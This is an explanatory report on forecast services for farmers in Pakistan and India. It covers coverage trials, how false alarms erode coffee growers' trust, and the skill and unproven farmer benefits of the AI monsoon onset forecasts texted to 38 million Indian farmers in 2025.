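The newest publication from the trial, the October 2026 version of Viviano and Rudder's paper, examines whether PxD needs to call everyone, given that farmers pass on what they hear. Calling more farmers helps those who get the calls, but the extra benefit to their neighbours may shrink once most people already know the forecast.

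To find out, the researchers used small differences in coverage. In the first wave, they compared tehsils where PxD called about 40 percent of farmers with tehsils where it called about 60 percent:

Marginal effect near 50 percent = (average outcome at 60 percent − average outcome at 40 percent) ÷ 0.2

This part of the trial used only the 25 high-coverage tehsils, with about 287,000 farmers. The second wave also varied coverage, this time around 70 percent, with tehsils at 60 and 80 percent. The result measures how fast the outcome changes as coverage rises, including the direct effect and the spillovers.

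The outcome was an index of how far farmers' guesses of the next day's temperatures were from PxD's forecast. The marginal effect of coverage was −4.00 (p = 0.02) near 50 percent coverage, so moving from 40 to 60 percent reduced the index by 0.8. Most of this reduction came from people who had not been called. The marginal effect was −0.31 (p = 0.41) near 70 percent, and Viviano and Rudder conclude that this is close to the best coverage. Calling 70 percent of Pakistan's roughly ten million farmers instead of all of them would save 0.3 × 10 million × $0.29, or about $870,000 a year, which they round to a million.

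The conclusion depends on small samples, 259 farmers in the first wave and 583 in the second. The researchers caution that failing to detect a marginal effect does not show that coverage is at its best level unless the test has enough statistical power. The second wave also took place later in the season, so the comparison assumes that the effects had not changed by then. The researchers tested for a change and found none, but that test also included few farmers.

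The saving is also small per person, at 29 cents for each of three million farmers. Leaving them out makes sense only if the calls would have been worth less than that to them. Viviano and Rudder estimate that calling everyone would improve the accuracy of farmers' guesses by at most 3 percent. But at 70 percent coverage, the guesses of farmers who got the calls were still somewhat closer to the forecast than their neighbours' (p = 0.09). The accuracy of temperature guesses may also be a poor guide to the value of a rain forecast, which has more to do with choosing a day to spray. The money would probably do more good if PxD used it to reach new areas, as Rudder and Viviano recommended in 2024 for organisations with a fixed budget.

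The 2026 version has no results on yields or profit, and it still cites the 2024 working paper for the effects on farmers' behaviour. *PxD Weather Forecast Based Advisory*, a project page of the Center for Economic Research in Pakistan (CERP), also describes a planned third group of farmers who would get forecasts combined with recommendations on what to do. The published results cover only forecasts without recommendations. Farmers who know that rain is coming may not need advice to put off spraying, but they may need help with less obvious choices, such as when wet weather makes it necessary to check the crop for pests.

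Services are moving towards combined advice anyway. PxD later designed the messages for the monsoon forecasts that India's government sent to 38 million farmers, according to PxD (2025). Dawn's *Farmers to get crop-specific climate advisories under FAO plan* (2026) reports that Pakistan's meteorological department and FAO are preparing advisories for cotton and rice farmers in south Punjab that match the forecast to the risks at each stage of the crop.

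## False alarms and trust among coffee growers in Karnataka

In Pakistan, farmers listened to slightly more of the weather calls where the rain forecasts were more accurate. Surendra, Cole and Harigaya (2025) studied this link more closely in *Weathering Climate Change* by following what coffee growers in Karnataka did after a forecast failed. Karnataka, a southern state, grows more than 70 percent of India's coffee. About 70 percent of its growers are on the list for a phone advice service that PxD and the Coffee Board of India run.

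Coffee plants need an inch or two of rain or irrigation in spring to flower, but heavy rain washes fertiliser away, and rain at harvest makes it hard to dry the beans. Growers had reason to doubt forecasts. In 2022 the India Meteorological Department predicted an early monsoon, and many growers cut back their shade trees in late May to prepare. On 17 June the rain had still not come and the young berries were exposed to the sun, according to The Hindu's *‘Wrong weather forecast’ puts coffee crop in Karnataka at risk*. A year later, 91 percent of the growers in the study said they received forecasts, but only a third trusted them.

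### The games

In July and August 2023, 1,212 growers played two games for small cash prizes. In the first, each grower advised a street seller which of two villages to visit. A tea seller does better in the rain, so if the chance of rain was 60 percent in one village and 90 percent in the other, the second was the better choice. The grower also staked between one and five points on the advice. A random draw at the stated odds then decided the weather, so every forecast was perfectly calibrated, and a failed forecast was no evidence that the next would be less reliable.

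Growers chose the better village 87.5 percent of the time after a forecast that had come true, and about 3 percentage points less often after one that had failed. They also staked 0.2 to 0.3 points less after a failed forecast, from an average of 4.2.

Most growers could tell which of two percentages was more favourable, but they found it harder to explain a single percentage. In the comparison group, about 40 percent passed test questions on probability and only 16 percent interpreted a forecast correctly. A video lesson on probability raised the share who passed by about 6 points, significant only at the 10 percent level, and hardly changed the share who interpreted a forecast correctly. In PxD's *Customized Weather Forecasts for Improved Farmer Decision Making* (2024), growers who had watched the lesson did better in the games at first, but their advantage shrank after they experienced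 false alarms.

After the games, the researchers offered growers a real forecast service by phone and asked what they would pay, using the same bidding method as in Telangana. Growers bid an average of 25.55 rupees a month. Delivery would cost about 8 rupees per user, assuming 50,000 users and an existing advice service. If PxD charged for the forecasts, the price that brought in the most money would be about 31 rupees. Half of the growers would subscribe at that price, and the cost per subscriber would rise to about 16 rupees, so the service would still cover its costs. The bids reflect what growers expected of the service before using it.

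### False alarms in the real service

Growers who had played the games began receiving calls in April 2024. Others joined in July and August, bringing the total to just over 27,000 growers. Every five days, an automated call gave the expected rain for the next five days in a square about 18 kilometres on each side. In some villages, chosen at random, the message included a probability, such as a 70 percent chance of rain with one inch expected, while in others it gave only the amount. The forecasts came from ECMWF's ensemble, which a private company adjusted for the region.

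The researchers counted a false alarm when the underlying forecast gave at least a 50 percent chance of rain and satellites then recorded none. Growers answered 60.6 percent of calls when the previous forecast had been right and 9.2 percentage points fewer after a false alarm, which is the 15 percent drop reported in the paper's introduction. But growers who live where forecasts often fail may differ in other ways from those who live elsewhere. When the researchers compared each grower only with their own behaviour at other times, the drop was 4.5 points, or about 7 percent. PxD's own summary, *Lab-in-the-field and Weather Forecast Service Experiment with Coffee Farmers*, gives this safer estimate.

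Dry weather itself is an unlikely explanation. In earlier years, growers called the advice line 29 percent more often after an unusually dry week in the monsoon, so a dry spell seems to make them want more information.

Growers were more forgiving when some rain fell but less than forecast, with a drop of only 1.2 points. That is fortunate, because the message gave the median forecast amount, and rain falls short of a correct median half the time.

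The table shows which growers reacted most. It uses the larger estimates, so the differences between groups mean more than the levels.

| Growers | Drop in calls answered after a false alarm (points) | Drop among other growers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Growing Arabica, the more weather-sensitive coffee | 12.5 | 7.2 |
| Without working irrigation | 10.2 | 8.6 |
| In areas with highly variable rainfall | 6.2 | 11.1 |

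The growers with the most to lose from bad weather were the quickest to stop answering. Growers in areas with variable rain were more patient, perhaps because their own guesses are also often wrong, so even an imperfect forecast is an improvement.

Answering a call is free, so a missed call may not mean much, and acting on the forecast matters more. In phone surveys of about 500 growers, those whose last forecast had been a false alarm were 14.5 percentage points less likely to say they had relied on the service for a decision in the past month, from a base of 54 percent. Their use of forecasts from any source did not fall significantly, so some may have switched to another forecast.

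### When the errors come

After a false alarm, the share of calls answered fell by 12.9 percentage points among growers who had received at least one wrong forecast in their first five. Among growers whose first five forecasts had all been correct, it fell by 8.3 points, a 36 percent smaller drop. In the surveys, this second group was also 17 points more likely to trust the service.

The number of growers makes this result look firmer than it is. Everyone in a square who joined at the same time heard the same forecasts, so the 27,000 growers had at most 33 different starts. The squares with a clean start may also have been wetter places, where forecasts of rain are rarely wrong.

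If the result is right, even a perfectly calibrated service can lose part of its audience to bad luck in the first month. Of growers who received five 70 percent forecasts in a row from such a service, only 17 percent would see all five come true (0.7⁵). With 90 percent forecasts, 59 percent would.

Surendra and colleagues describe the growers' trust with a simple rule:

Trust after forecast t = (1 − θ/t) × trust before + (θ/t) × outcome

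The outcome is 1 if the forecast was right and 0 if it was wrong, and θ sets how strongly people react. If θ is 1, trust is the share of forecasts that have been right so far, and the order of the errors makes no lasting difference. The researchers set θ to 0.2 in their simulations, which gives the first forecast almost seven times the weight of the tenth. If the first forecast is wrong, trust falls by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and is still 0.07 lower after 200 forecasts, nearly three years of calls. The real service had been running for less than a year, so an effect that lasts for years is a prediction of the model.

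The researchers recommend giving priority to accuracy in the early stages. A provider can't improve its forecasts at will, but it can choose when to start. In the monsoon, a forecast of some rain within five days is nearly always right in these hills, so starting then would make early false alarms unlikely. However, growers would come to expect a level of accuracy that might not last until spring, when rain is probably harder to predict and they need to know whether to irrigate for flowering.

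### Explaining the percentages

One possible remedy is to explain what a percentage means. In 391 villages that received probabilities, the researchers randomly chose about half to get an extra call every two weeks from August to October 2024. The recorded message explained that an 80 percent chance of rain means rain 8 times out of 10, and that forecasts may occasionally be wrong.

The explanations helped a little. In villages that received them, each 10-point rise in the share of wrong forecasts went with a 9.2-point fall in the share of calls answered, compared with 9.9 points in villages without them. But growers in the villages with explanations answered about 3 percentage points fewer forecast calls overall. The researchers estimate that the extra calls would not have increased the audience even if every forecast had been wrong.

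Surendra and colleagues blame fatigue from too many calls, and growers also answered fewer of the ordinary advice calls. But the message itself may have contributed, since growers who got it were 8 percentage points less likely to say they trusted the forecasts they used. Reminding people every two weeks that a forecast can be wrong is honest, but it gives them a reason to trust it less. Including the explanation in the forecast call would avoid the extra calls, though the study did not test this.

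### Mistake or sensible learning

Part of the growers' reaction is good reasoning, because a careful learner would react more strongly to an early error than to a later one. When growers joined, a recorded message told them how accurate the forecasts had been over the past six years. The researchers had earlier put that accuracy at 92 or 96 percent, depending on the district. Suppose a grower thinks the service is equally likely to be good, with 8 percent of forecasts wrong as advertised, or poor, with 40 percent wrong. If the first forecast fails, the chance that the service is good falls from 50 percent to 17 percent, since 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.40) is one sixth. If the failure comes after five correct forecasts, the chance is 63 percent.

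This learner would also reach 63 percent if the failure came first and the five successes followed. The order matters only if the grower stops answering after the failure and never hears the forecasts that would have restored the service's reputation. A grower could easily make this mistake, but answering takes only a minute, and growers valued each call at roughly 4 rupees, based on 25 rupees a month for about six calls.

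Other results are harder to justify as learning. Growers made worse choices in the games after a failure, even though the odds were exactly as stated, but some may have become cautious after losing points. False alarms in the games also lowered what growers would pay for the real service by 2.7 rupees a month, or about 10 percent, although a random draw in a game is unrelated to a meteorologist's skill.

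The clearest sign of a mistake is that growers who had heard a probability reacted to a false alarm at least as strongly as growers who had heard only an amount. After a false alarm, the share of calls answered was 9.8 points lower in the first group and 8.3 points lower in the second. Someone who takes "70 percent" at face value should be less surprised by a dry week than someone told to expect an inch of rain. The growers either paid little attention to the percentage or did not believe it.

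The evidence fits growers learning sensibly from false alarms but also overreacting somewhat. The paper does not report two results that would help to separate these. One is whether growers lost less trust when no rain followed a 60 percent forecast than when none followed a 95 percent forecast, as they should if they take the probabilities into account. The other is how often rain followed the 70 percent forecasts. If it did so less than 70 percent of the time, the service was overconfident and the growers were right to trust it less.

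### Experiments with students and surveys on tornadoes

American laboratory studies are more encouraging about stated probabilities. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, had students decide whether to salt a town's roads on each of 60 winter nights. Salting cost 1,000 dollars and a freeze on unsalted roads cost 5,000, so salting was worth the cost whenever the chance of a freeze was above 20 percent. LeClerc varied the probability of a freeze at which a computer advised them to salt.

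With the best threshold, 20 percent, the computer recommended salt on 45 nights, and the roads froze on only 16 of them. Raising the threshold to 40 percent cut the share of recommendations that were false alarms from 64 to 53 percent, but the computer missed 11 of the 18 freezes.

Among the 354 students in the analysis, trust rose as false alarms fell. Raising the threshold from 20 to 30 percent did not significantly change the quality of their decisions or how often they followed the advice. Adding the probability of a freeze to the advice improved both. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) reported these results in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*.

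Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, had students play 100 rounds of a similar game. Some saw the probability of a loss, some saw a recommendation, and others saw both or neither. When the forecast called for something other than their usual choice, students who saw probabilities made the right choice about 90 percent of the time, and those who saw recommendations about 65 percent. When the forecast confirmed their usual choice, recommendations worked better. False alarms made students in every group less willing to depart from their usual choice, especially those who saw only recommendations. In a second experiment, explaining how the recommendation was worked out helped little, and the explanatory calls in Karnataka had a similarly small effect.

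The student studies and the Karnataka study measure different outcomes, and a stated probability can help people decide well without keeping them listening after an error. The students also saw a new probability every few seconds and quickly learned what to expect, whereas the growers heard one every five days, alongside a rainfall amount that was easier to remember. *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*, a research review, concludes that ordinary people can use probabilities if forecasters present them well, and that decisions generally improve. This is less certain for smallholders. *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures*, which surveys earlier reviews on communicating risk, found that most concerned health, with a bias towards North America and Europe.

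Evidence from real emergencies is mixed. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a survey of about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States, found no link between a county's share of false alarms and whether residents took shelter. An earlier study, *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter), found more deaths and injuries in areas with more false alarms, after allowing for how strong and frequent the tornadoes were. The survey relied on what people remembered and reported, which may explain some of the disagreement.

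False tornado warnings may also damage trust less than wrong rain forecasts, because most people in a warned county cannot tell whether a tornado touched down a few miles away. Lim and colleagues found that residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. A grower can check a rain forecast by looking outside. Farmers are therefore likely to scrutinize a forecast service more closely than residents scrutinize a warning system, and they will probably react more strongly to errors.

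### Shading the forecast

A provider that loses users after errors has a reason to avoid the errors users mind most, even if this makes its forecasts less accurate. The forecasts would then lack what Murphy calls consistency, a match with what the forecaster thinks.

The Karnataka figures show how strong the temptation to shade forecasts could be. The share of calls that growers answered was 4.5 percentage points lower after a false alarm and 3.4 points lower after a miss. Suppose a provider can send only "rain" or "no rain" and wants only to keep people answering. If the chance of rain is p, predicting rain loses 4.5 × (1 − p) points on average and predicting none loses 3.4 × p, so the provider would do best to predict rain only when p is above 57 percent. That threshold is only illustrative, because there were few misses and the estimate for them is imprecise. But a grower with beans drying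 in the open, who can cover them cheaply, may want to know when the chance is 20 percent. Nothing in the study suggests that PxD shaded its forecasts.

If people mind misses more than false alarms, the bias goes the other way. In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (2008), Bickel and Kim checked 14 months of the American broadcaster's forecasts at 42 places. Its short-range probabilities between 40 and 90 percent were well calibrated, but overall the forecasts leaned towards rain, especially from April to September. People who plan a day outdoors and get soaked probably complain more than people who carried an umbrella for nothing, though the data cannot prove that this was the motive. In a follow-up paper, *Comparing NWS POP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim attributed the company's pattern of calibration to its forecasting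 policies and tools, such as its avoidance of 50 percent forecasts.

Public agencies face similar pressures. Mackie's *'Deaf Ears'* (2016) describes emergency managers who are tempted to play down a threat or delay alerting people because they fear the public will tire of warnings. Since 2012, American forecasters have issued fewer false tornado alarms, but they have also detected a smaller share of tornadoes and given shorter notice. Lim and colleagues link this to an emphasis on cutting false alarms. That emphasis may be reasonable if false alarms lead to deaths, but it means forecasters are deciding how much risk people in a tornado's path should take.

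Giving probabilities lets a service leave that choice to the user, but only if the provider does not bias them too. The Brier score, on which lower is better, discourages such bias. If the true chance is 25 percent, a forecast of 25 percent has an expected score of 0.1875, and a forecast of 40 percent has one of 0.21. A provider paid by Brier score does best by reporting what it believes, while one paid by calls answered may do better by reporting something else. Bickel and Kim detected the Weather Channel's bias by comparing a long record of its forecasts with the rain that fell. Funders could check farm services the same way if they required providers to keep every forecast they send.

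## AI monsoon forecasts for 38 million Indian farmers

In 2025, India's agriculture ministry texted weekly monsoon forecasts to about 38 million farmers in 13 states, which PxD calls the largest delivery of AI weather forecasts to farmers anywhere. Each forecast gave the chances that the monsoon would start locally in each of the next four weeks. The scientists who made the forecasts put them in a public archive as they produced them, so anyone can check them. There is good evidence that the forecasts were skilful, but much thinner evidence that farmers gained from them. Two trials that could add to the evidence on farmers' gains have not reported results.

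### Choosing the models

A group led from the University of Chicago needed a model to predict local monsoon onset up to four weeks ahead. Masiwal and colleagues tested six AI weather models and ECMWF's physical model, the IFS. The AI models were ECMWF's AIFS, Google's GraphCast, GenCast and NeuralGCM, and two versions of Fudan University's FuXi. The researchers divided India into squares about 400 kilometres on a side, roughly ten of which cover the core monsoon zone.

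The researchers counted onset as the first five-day wet spell after 2 June with at least as much rain as a typical wet spell in that grid square. The agronomic definition they started from also rejects a wet spell if a ten-day dry spell follows within 30 days. Applying that rule to a forecast 15 days ahead requires rainfall forecasts 45 days ahead, and no current model is good enough for that. So they used a cut-off of 2 June instead, the median date on which the monsoon reaches Kerala. About 74 percent of false starts come before then, so the cut-off removes them. The rest still count as onsets, although a farmer who sowed on one could lose the seed.

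Gupta, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Operational benchmarking of AI and NWP models for false monsoon onset prediction*, tested how well the same seven models predicted false starts. In central India, the models that give probabilities had some skill up to 30 days ahead, but were overconfident when they gave high probabilities.

Masiwal and colleagues ran each model twice a week from early May, as a forecaster who did not know the onset date would have to. Tests that start the model a few days before a known onset cannot measure how often it raises a false alarm in the weeks before. The researchers also needed years outside the AI models' training data. Most of the models were trained on weather up to about 2018, which leaves only six monsoons. AI models take little compute to run, so the researchers could add the years 1965 to 1978, before most of the training data begin. Forecasts for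 those years start from a less accurate picture of the atmosphere because there were few satellite observations.

Up to 15 days ahead, most models predicted onset dates in the core zone about two days closer to the true date than climatology did. From 16 to 30 days ahead, most models did no better than climatology, though the IFS and GenCast had some skill up to about three weeks ahead.

The models predicted the large-scale winds that change when the monsoon arrives better than they predicted rain. Up to 15 days ahead, most models' errors were three to four days smaller than climatology's, and most still had some skill at 16 to 30 days. Winds over a whole region are easier to predict than rain in one place. The wind comparison also favoured the models, because most of them had learned from the dataset the researchers used to check the winds. The researchers checked the rain forecasts, which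 are the ones farmers need, against India's rain gauges.

No model was best in every region and on every score, and there were too few seasons to rank them with confidence. The group chose AIFS and NeuralGCM for the ministry's forecasts largely by elimination:

- FuXi-S2S, one of the two FuXi versions, had no public code, so the group could not run it.
- GraphCast had too little skill at longer lead times.
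- The other version of FuXi failed to predict any onset at all in some summers.
- GenCast needed about a hundred times as much computing as the others, so the group could not test it on as many years.

The benchmark does not support the University of Chicago announcement's claim that the two chosen models "consistently outperformed other AI and conventional models". Over lead times of up to 30 days, the IFS had higher Brier skill than NeuralGCM in the recent test years, and GenCast matched or beat most of the other models in the years for which the researchers ran it.

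In the unusual 2025 season, the monsoon reached the mainland on 24 May, eight days early, and five days later it stopped moving north for more than two weeks. AIFS and NeuralGCM, run from the weather conditions of 20 May, both predicted the early rain and the pause. The table gives their scores in the core monsoon zone for the whole period leading up to onset.

| 2025 season | Climatology | AIFS | NeuralGCM |
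|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, 1 to 15 days ahead | 6 days | 2.3 days | 2.5 days |
| Onsets missed, 1 to 15 days ahead | 39% | 18.5% | 17% |
| Average error, 16 to 30 days ahead | 6 days | 6.8 days | 4.9 days |
| Onsets missed, 16 to 30 days ahead | 17.6% | 23.9% | 11.8% |

NeuralGCM and AIFS both did much better than climatology up to 15 days ahead. Beyond that, NeuralGCM did somewhat better than climatology and AIFS somewhat worse. The ten squares are next to each other and the same pause affected most of them, so the table is evidence from little more than one event.

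### What farmers can already see

Aitken and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Masiwal's, show how much ordinary climatology can flatter a model when the rains are late. Their example is an area around 18°N, mostly in Telangana. Suppose the monsoon has not started there by 26 June. The historical record gives a 9 percent chance of onset in the following week, because in most years the monsoon has arrived by then. But a farmer looking at dry fields knows that this is not one of those years. The right calculation is:

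Chance of onset next week, given none so far = chance of onset next week ÷ chance of onset after today

The researchers' answer is 42 percent, which implies that the monsoon starts after 26 June in about 21 percent of years.

An AI model can easily beat the 9 percent climatology forecast and still be less accurate than the farmer's own expectation. Suppose the true chance is 42 percent, as the farmer expects, and the model gives 25 percent. The average squared error is then about 0.35 for climatology, 0.27 for the model and 0.24 for the farmer. The model's skill is 23 percent against climatology and −12 percent against the farmer. An official who saw only the first skill figure might send the forecast to millions of people who would have been better off without it.

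The evolving-expectations baseline applies this calculation to every place and date. In tests on 2000 to 2024, it beat ordinary climatology at every lead time from one to four weeks. It also beat NeuralGCM's raw probabilities. After the researchers corrected NeuralGCM's overconfidence, the baseline still scored better on some measures at longer lead times, although it uses only a calendar and old rain-gauge records.

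Aitken and colleagues argue that nobody should send farmers a forecast that cannot beat this baseline. Beyond one week, the AI models did not beat it on their own. Masiwal and colleagues measured skill against ordinary climatology, which is easier to beat, so some of the skill they found would probably disappear against this baseline.

### The blended model

The group's solution was to combine the AI models with the historical record. The blended model covers squares of two degrees, a little over 200 kilometres on a side, and works as follows:

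1. For each square, it takes the onset dates of the past 124 years and smooths them into a curve of probabilities. It then removes the dates that have already passed and rescales the rest. This is the evolving-expectations baseline, and it gives a chance of onset for each of the next four weeks and for any time after that.

2. AIFS and NeuralGCM forecast the daily rain. For each of the four weeks, the blended model finds the wettest five-day total in each forecast and subtracts the amount that counts as a wet spell in that square. It also finds the driest ten-day total, which may indicate a dry spell.

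3. A statistical method called multinomial logistic regression finds the weights on these numbers that would best have predicted past onsets. For each week j it fits:

   log(chance of onset in week j ÷ chance of onset after week 4) = weighted sum of the historical chances and the forecast rain

4. The sum also includes products of the historical chances and the forecast rain. These let the model discount a predicted wet spell at a time of year when wet spells often turn out to be false starts, and trust it more when a true onset is likely.

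5. The model turns the results into five probabilities that add up to 100 percent.

The blended model predicts onset by the stricter agronomic definition, including its dry-spell rule. It does not need rainfall forecasts 60 days ahead because it learns from history how often dry spells follow early rain. The definition also excludes rain before the monsoon reaches Kerala, because farmers in focus groups said they did not generally think of April and May rain as part of the monsoon.

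For 2000 to 2024, the blended model's Brier score over all four weeks was 5 to 10 percent better than climatology's. Forecasts one week ahead were about 25 percent better than climatology but only 15 percent better than the evolving-expectations baseline, so a good part of that 25 percent reflects what farmers could already see. The advantage over this baseline shrank with lead time but was still positive at four weeks, which is impressive because leading models have almost no skill in forecasting weekly rainfall three to four weeks ahead.

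The forecasts that the ministry sent in 2025 improved on climatology by about 20 percent. The blended model was about as accurate that year as in a typical year, but its skill relative to climatology rose because the stalled monsoon made climatology's forecasts worse.

The regression has about 150 weights, fitted to 25 seasons in 32 squares. Neighbouring squares often share the same weather, so the model risked fitting quirks of those years. The researchers guarded against this by predicting each year with weights learned from the other 24, and by testing the model on 1965 to 1978. In the older period the probabilities were still well calibrated, but the gains were smaller, and the advantage over the evolving-expectations baseline lasted three weeks instead of four. Poorer weather data may explain the difference, or the model may have fitted the recent years slightly too closely. AIFS and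 NeuralGCM had also trained on most of the recent years. The 2025 forecasts are the best test because the scientists archived them before the rains, but they cover only one season.

A simpler way to combine forecasts is to average their probabilities. The blended model beat every such average in the recent period, even when the researchers chose the weights with hindsight. In the older period, the best average did slightly better than the blended model on one of the three scores.

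### Why send probabilities

Aitken and colleagues use decision theory to argue that farmers should get probabilities instead of a yes or no. A farmer who knows the probability can always work out what the yes-or-no message would have been, so she can do at least as well as with that message. This applies a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1953.

Like Asha, Bala and Chitra, farmers differ in the probability at which they should act. At a 30 percent chance of a false start, a family with a salary in town may sow while a family that depends on its crop waits, but a yes-or-no message gives both the same advice.

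The argument assumes that the probabilities are well calibrated and that farmers understand them. The second assumption is doubtful, since only 16 percent of the comparison group of coffee growers in Karnataka interpreted a forecast correctly. If farmers misread a percentage, a plain sentence could serve them better. Aitken and colleagues recognise that understanding depends on the wording and recommend testing messages carefully. The farmers PxD consulted before its 2024 messages wanted precise dates, simple wording and information about how accurate past forecasts had been. A text message has little room for all of that and a set of probabilities.

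Second, they argue that the forecast should include what farmers already know. Some farmers combine a forecast with their own observations, so any new information helps them. Others replace their own view with the forecast. In the example above, such a farmer would move from 42 percent to 25 percent and make worse decisions. The forecaster cannot tell the two groups apart. Aitken and colleagues prove that if a forecast is calibrated and includes everything farmers assume it includes, no farmer is worse off on average for receiving it.

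The average is over many possible seasons, so a farmer can still lose in a particular year. The proof also assumes that one farmer's decisions do not affect another's income. That is reasonable for a small trial but less so for messages to 38 million people, since Rosenzweig and Udry found that the national forecast changes village wages.

Farmers could also count the same information twice. Someone who reads "42 percent" on 26 June may think the chance must be higher because the rain is already late, without realising that the forecast already accounts for the delay. The Telangana farmers made the opposite mistake and moved only part of the way towards a good forecast. That loses some of the benefit but should do little harm.

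Aitken and colleagues also argue for measuring changes in farmers' decisions instead of their profits, which a later section discusses.

### The messages of 2024 and 2025

The ministry first tried mass messages in 2024, without AI. PxD's *Weather Forecast Dissemination 2024*, an entry in its registry of experiments, describes two types of forecast. About 8.6 million farmers in five states received the India Meteorological Department's forecast of total seasonal rainfall. The organisers chose districts where local rainfall had tended to follow the department's national forecast, which makes sense because Rosenzweig and Udry found little skill in many other districts. In Telangana, 850,000 farmers received a local forecast of the monsoon's onset from the Potsdam Institute, which also supplied the forecast in the 250-village trial.

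Accounts of the programme usually give a total of 9.45 million farmers, which adds the two groups together. But about 400,000 farmers got both forecasts, so the number of individual farmers was closer to 9.05 million.

In 2025 the AI-based onset forecasts replaced both. The ministry texted the forecasts mostly to farmers registered with PM-Kisan, a scheme that pays income support to people who own farmland, so tenants and labourers without land were probably left out. The state of Odisha also made automated calls to nearly a million farmers.

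The group did not offer forecasts in areas where dry spells often follow the first rains, or where the onset date varies a lot within one grid square. This kept the forecasts reliable, but farmers who face frequent false starts may need a forecast most.

Because the monsoon came early, it had already passed the southernmost of the 32 planned squares when the messages began in late May, so only farmers in the other 28 received forecasts. In seven of those, the rains had already started, by the agronomic definition, before the first message went out. In another five, a message went out one to three days after the rains had started, and the paper does not make clear whether farmers there had also received earlier, more useful messages. The forecasts therefore came too late in between 7 and 12 of the 28 squares.

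Some of the messages were late because of how the monsoon's arrival was defined. The ministry kept sending forecasts to a square until the India Meteorological Department had declared the monsoon's arrival over at least half of it. The department bases its declaration on meteorological signs that need not match the rainfall in farmers' fields, so some farmers may have received a forecast of the monsoon's arrival when their fields were already wet.

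Aitken and colleagues left late messages out of their scores because they are weak evidence of the model's quality. That is reasonable for judging a model, but a farmer who received a late message got no benefit from it. The skill figures for 2025 therefore cover only forecasts that arrived in time to be useful.

### Did the farmers benefit?

The government described the 2025 programme as a successful pilot and reported that 31 to 52 percent of the farmers surveyed afterwards said they had changed their plans because of the forecast (Agri Times, 2026). PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*, another registry entry, describes the follow-up surveys, which sampled 7,275 farmers in Madhya Pradesh, 4,050 in Bihar and 15,000 in Odisha.

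All of these farmers were on the lists for the messages, so there was no comparison group. Many farmers without a forecast would also have changed their plans when the monsoon stalled and their fields stayed dry. If 25 percent of them would have reported a change (an invented figure), the forecasts would account for only 6 to 27 percentage points of the changes. Farmers can also easily credit a message when an interviewer asks about it, especially an interviewer from the ministry's own call centre.

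In Odisha, the organisers drew 70 percent of the first survey sample from farmers who had answered and listened to more forecast calls than average the year before. The second survey sampled only farmers who had picked up a recent call. This is a sensible way to learn what listeners thought of the messages, but the percentages cannot be generalised to all 38 million recipients.

The 2024 survey has the same weakness on a smaller scale. PxD's *Scaling Insights* (2025) reports that 90 percent of 339 recipients said the forecasts had helped them make better planting decisions, but only 39 percent had used them to decide when to plant and 30 percent to decide which crops to grow.

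Better evidence could come from a randomised trial in Odisha. The state's phone system could not call everyone, so officials randomly chose 57 blocks (the administrative areas below a district) to receive calls from 22 May to 16 June 2025. Farmers in the other blocks got only the ministry's texts. PxD's registry lists 61 comparison blocks, while *Experimental study of Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination (Round 1)* (Harigaya, 2025) lists 60. The registry also lists a survey of 1,007 farmers in the blocks with calls and 1,051 in the others.

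The trial measures whether farmers remembered the forecast, what they planted and when, and how much of the crop they lost. Neither registry entry gives results. PxD lists the experiment as completed, while Harigaya's entry, last updated in October 2025, lists it as ongoing.

The results, when they come, will show only the effect of adding calls to texts. If farmers had already learned everything from the texts, the calls would make no difference, however valuable the forecast was. If few people read the texts, the trial would come closer to measuring the value of the forecast itself. By a rough calculation, with about 17 farmers per block, the trial could detect a difference of around 8 percentage points in the share of farmers who changed a decision, but probably not a realistic change in profits. The researchers registered the trial in October 2025, after the first round of interviews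 in August, so they did not publish their list of outcomes before they began collecting data.

The 2024 programme could provide more evidence because it included a randomised trial in Telangana. The organisers randomly assigned sub-districts so that either 30 or 90 percent of farmers in each would receive the onset forecast, a design similar to the Pakistani trial's. They planned to survey about 2,500 farmers in person around harvest time about their income, consumption and household finances. PxD's registry entry gives no results for this trial either, though the messages went out in May and June 2024. The forecast did not come from an AI model, but the trial could show whether text messages change what farmers do as much as the interviewers' visits did in the 250 villages.

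Michael Kremer, a Nobel laureate in economics, makes the strongest claim for the programme in the University of Chicago's announcement, where he says that sending AI forecasts is "likely generating more than $100 for farmers for each dollar invested". The announcement includes no calculation to support this figure. Kremer is a co-founder of PxD, a co-director of the initiative that chose the forecasts and a co-author of both papers on them.

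The claim is less far-fetched than it sounds, because texts are very cheap. If a season's messages cost 5 US cents per farmer (an invented figure), a return of 100 to 1 would require an average gain of 5 dollars. That is about a third of one percent of the 1,443 dollars that the average farm in the Telangana trial's comparison group spent. But the 5 dollars is an average over everyone on the list, including farmers who never read the text or got it after the rain had started. If only one farmer in ten used the forecast, each of them would have to gain 50 dollars. No study has measured gains from the 2025 messages. The Telangana trial found no clear increase in profits, so it does not support a particular figure.

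*India's AI monsoon predictions 'inspire investment'* (2025), an article on the news site SciDev.Net, repeats the number anyway, and its summary says, without giving evidence, that the warnings helped farmers avoid crop failure. The article also quotes a sceptic, Arun Shanker, a plant physiologist at India's Central Research Institute for Dryland Agriculture. He points out that a wrong early forecast can leave farmers with dead seedlings, the cost of sowing again and lost time in the season. He thinks that messages should also cover soil moisture, heat stress and how sensitive the crop is at each stage. That detail would help some farmers but make the messages longer and harder to understand.

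The published accounts feature one farmer, Parasnath Tiwari of Madhya Pradesh, who said the forecast of the monsoon's arrival was accurate. He prepared his fields earlier and switched to more lucrative crops because he was confident the season would be long enough. He also shared the forecasts with other farmers in his area. His choice fits what the Telangana researchers found among farmers who received good news. But the organisers chose his story, and a programme with 38 million recipients would have some satisfied farmers even if it had no effect on average.

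### The 2026 season

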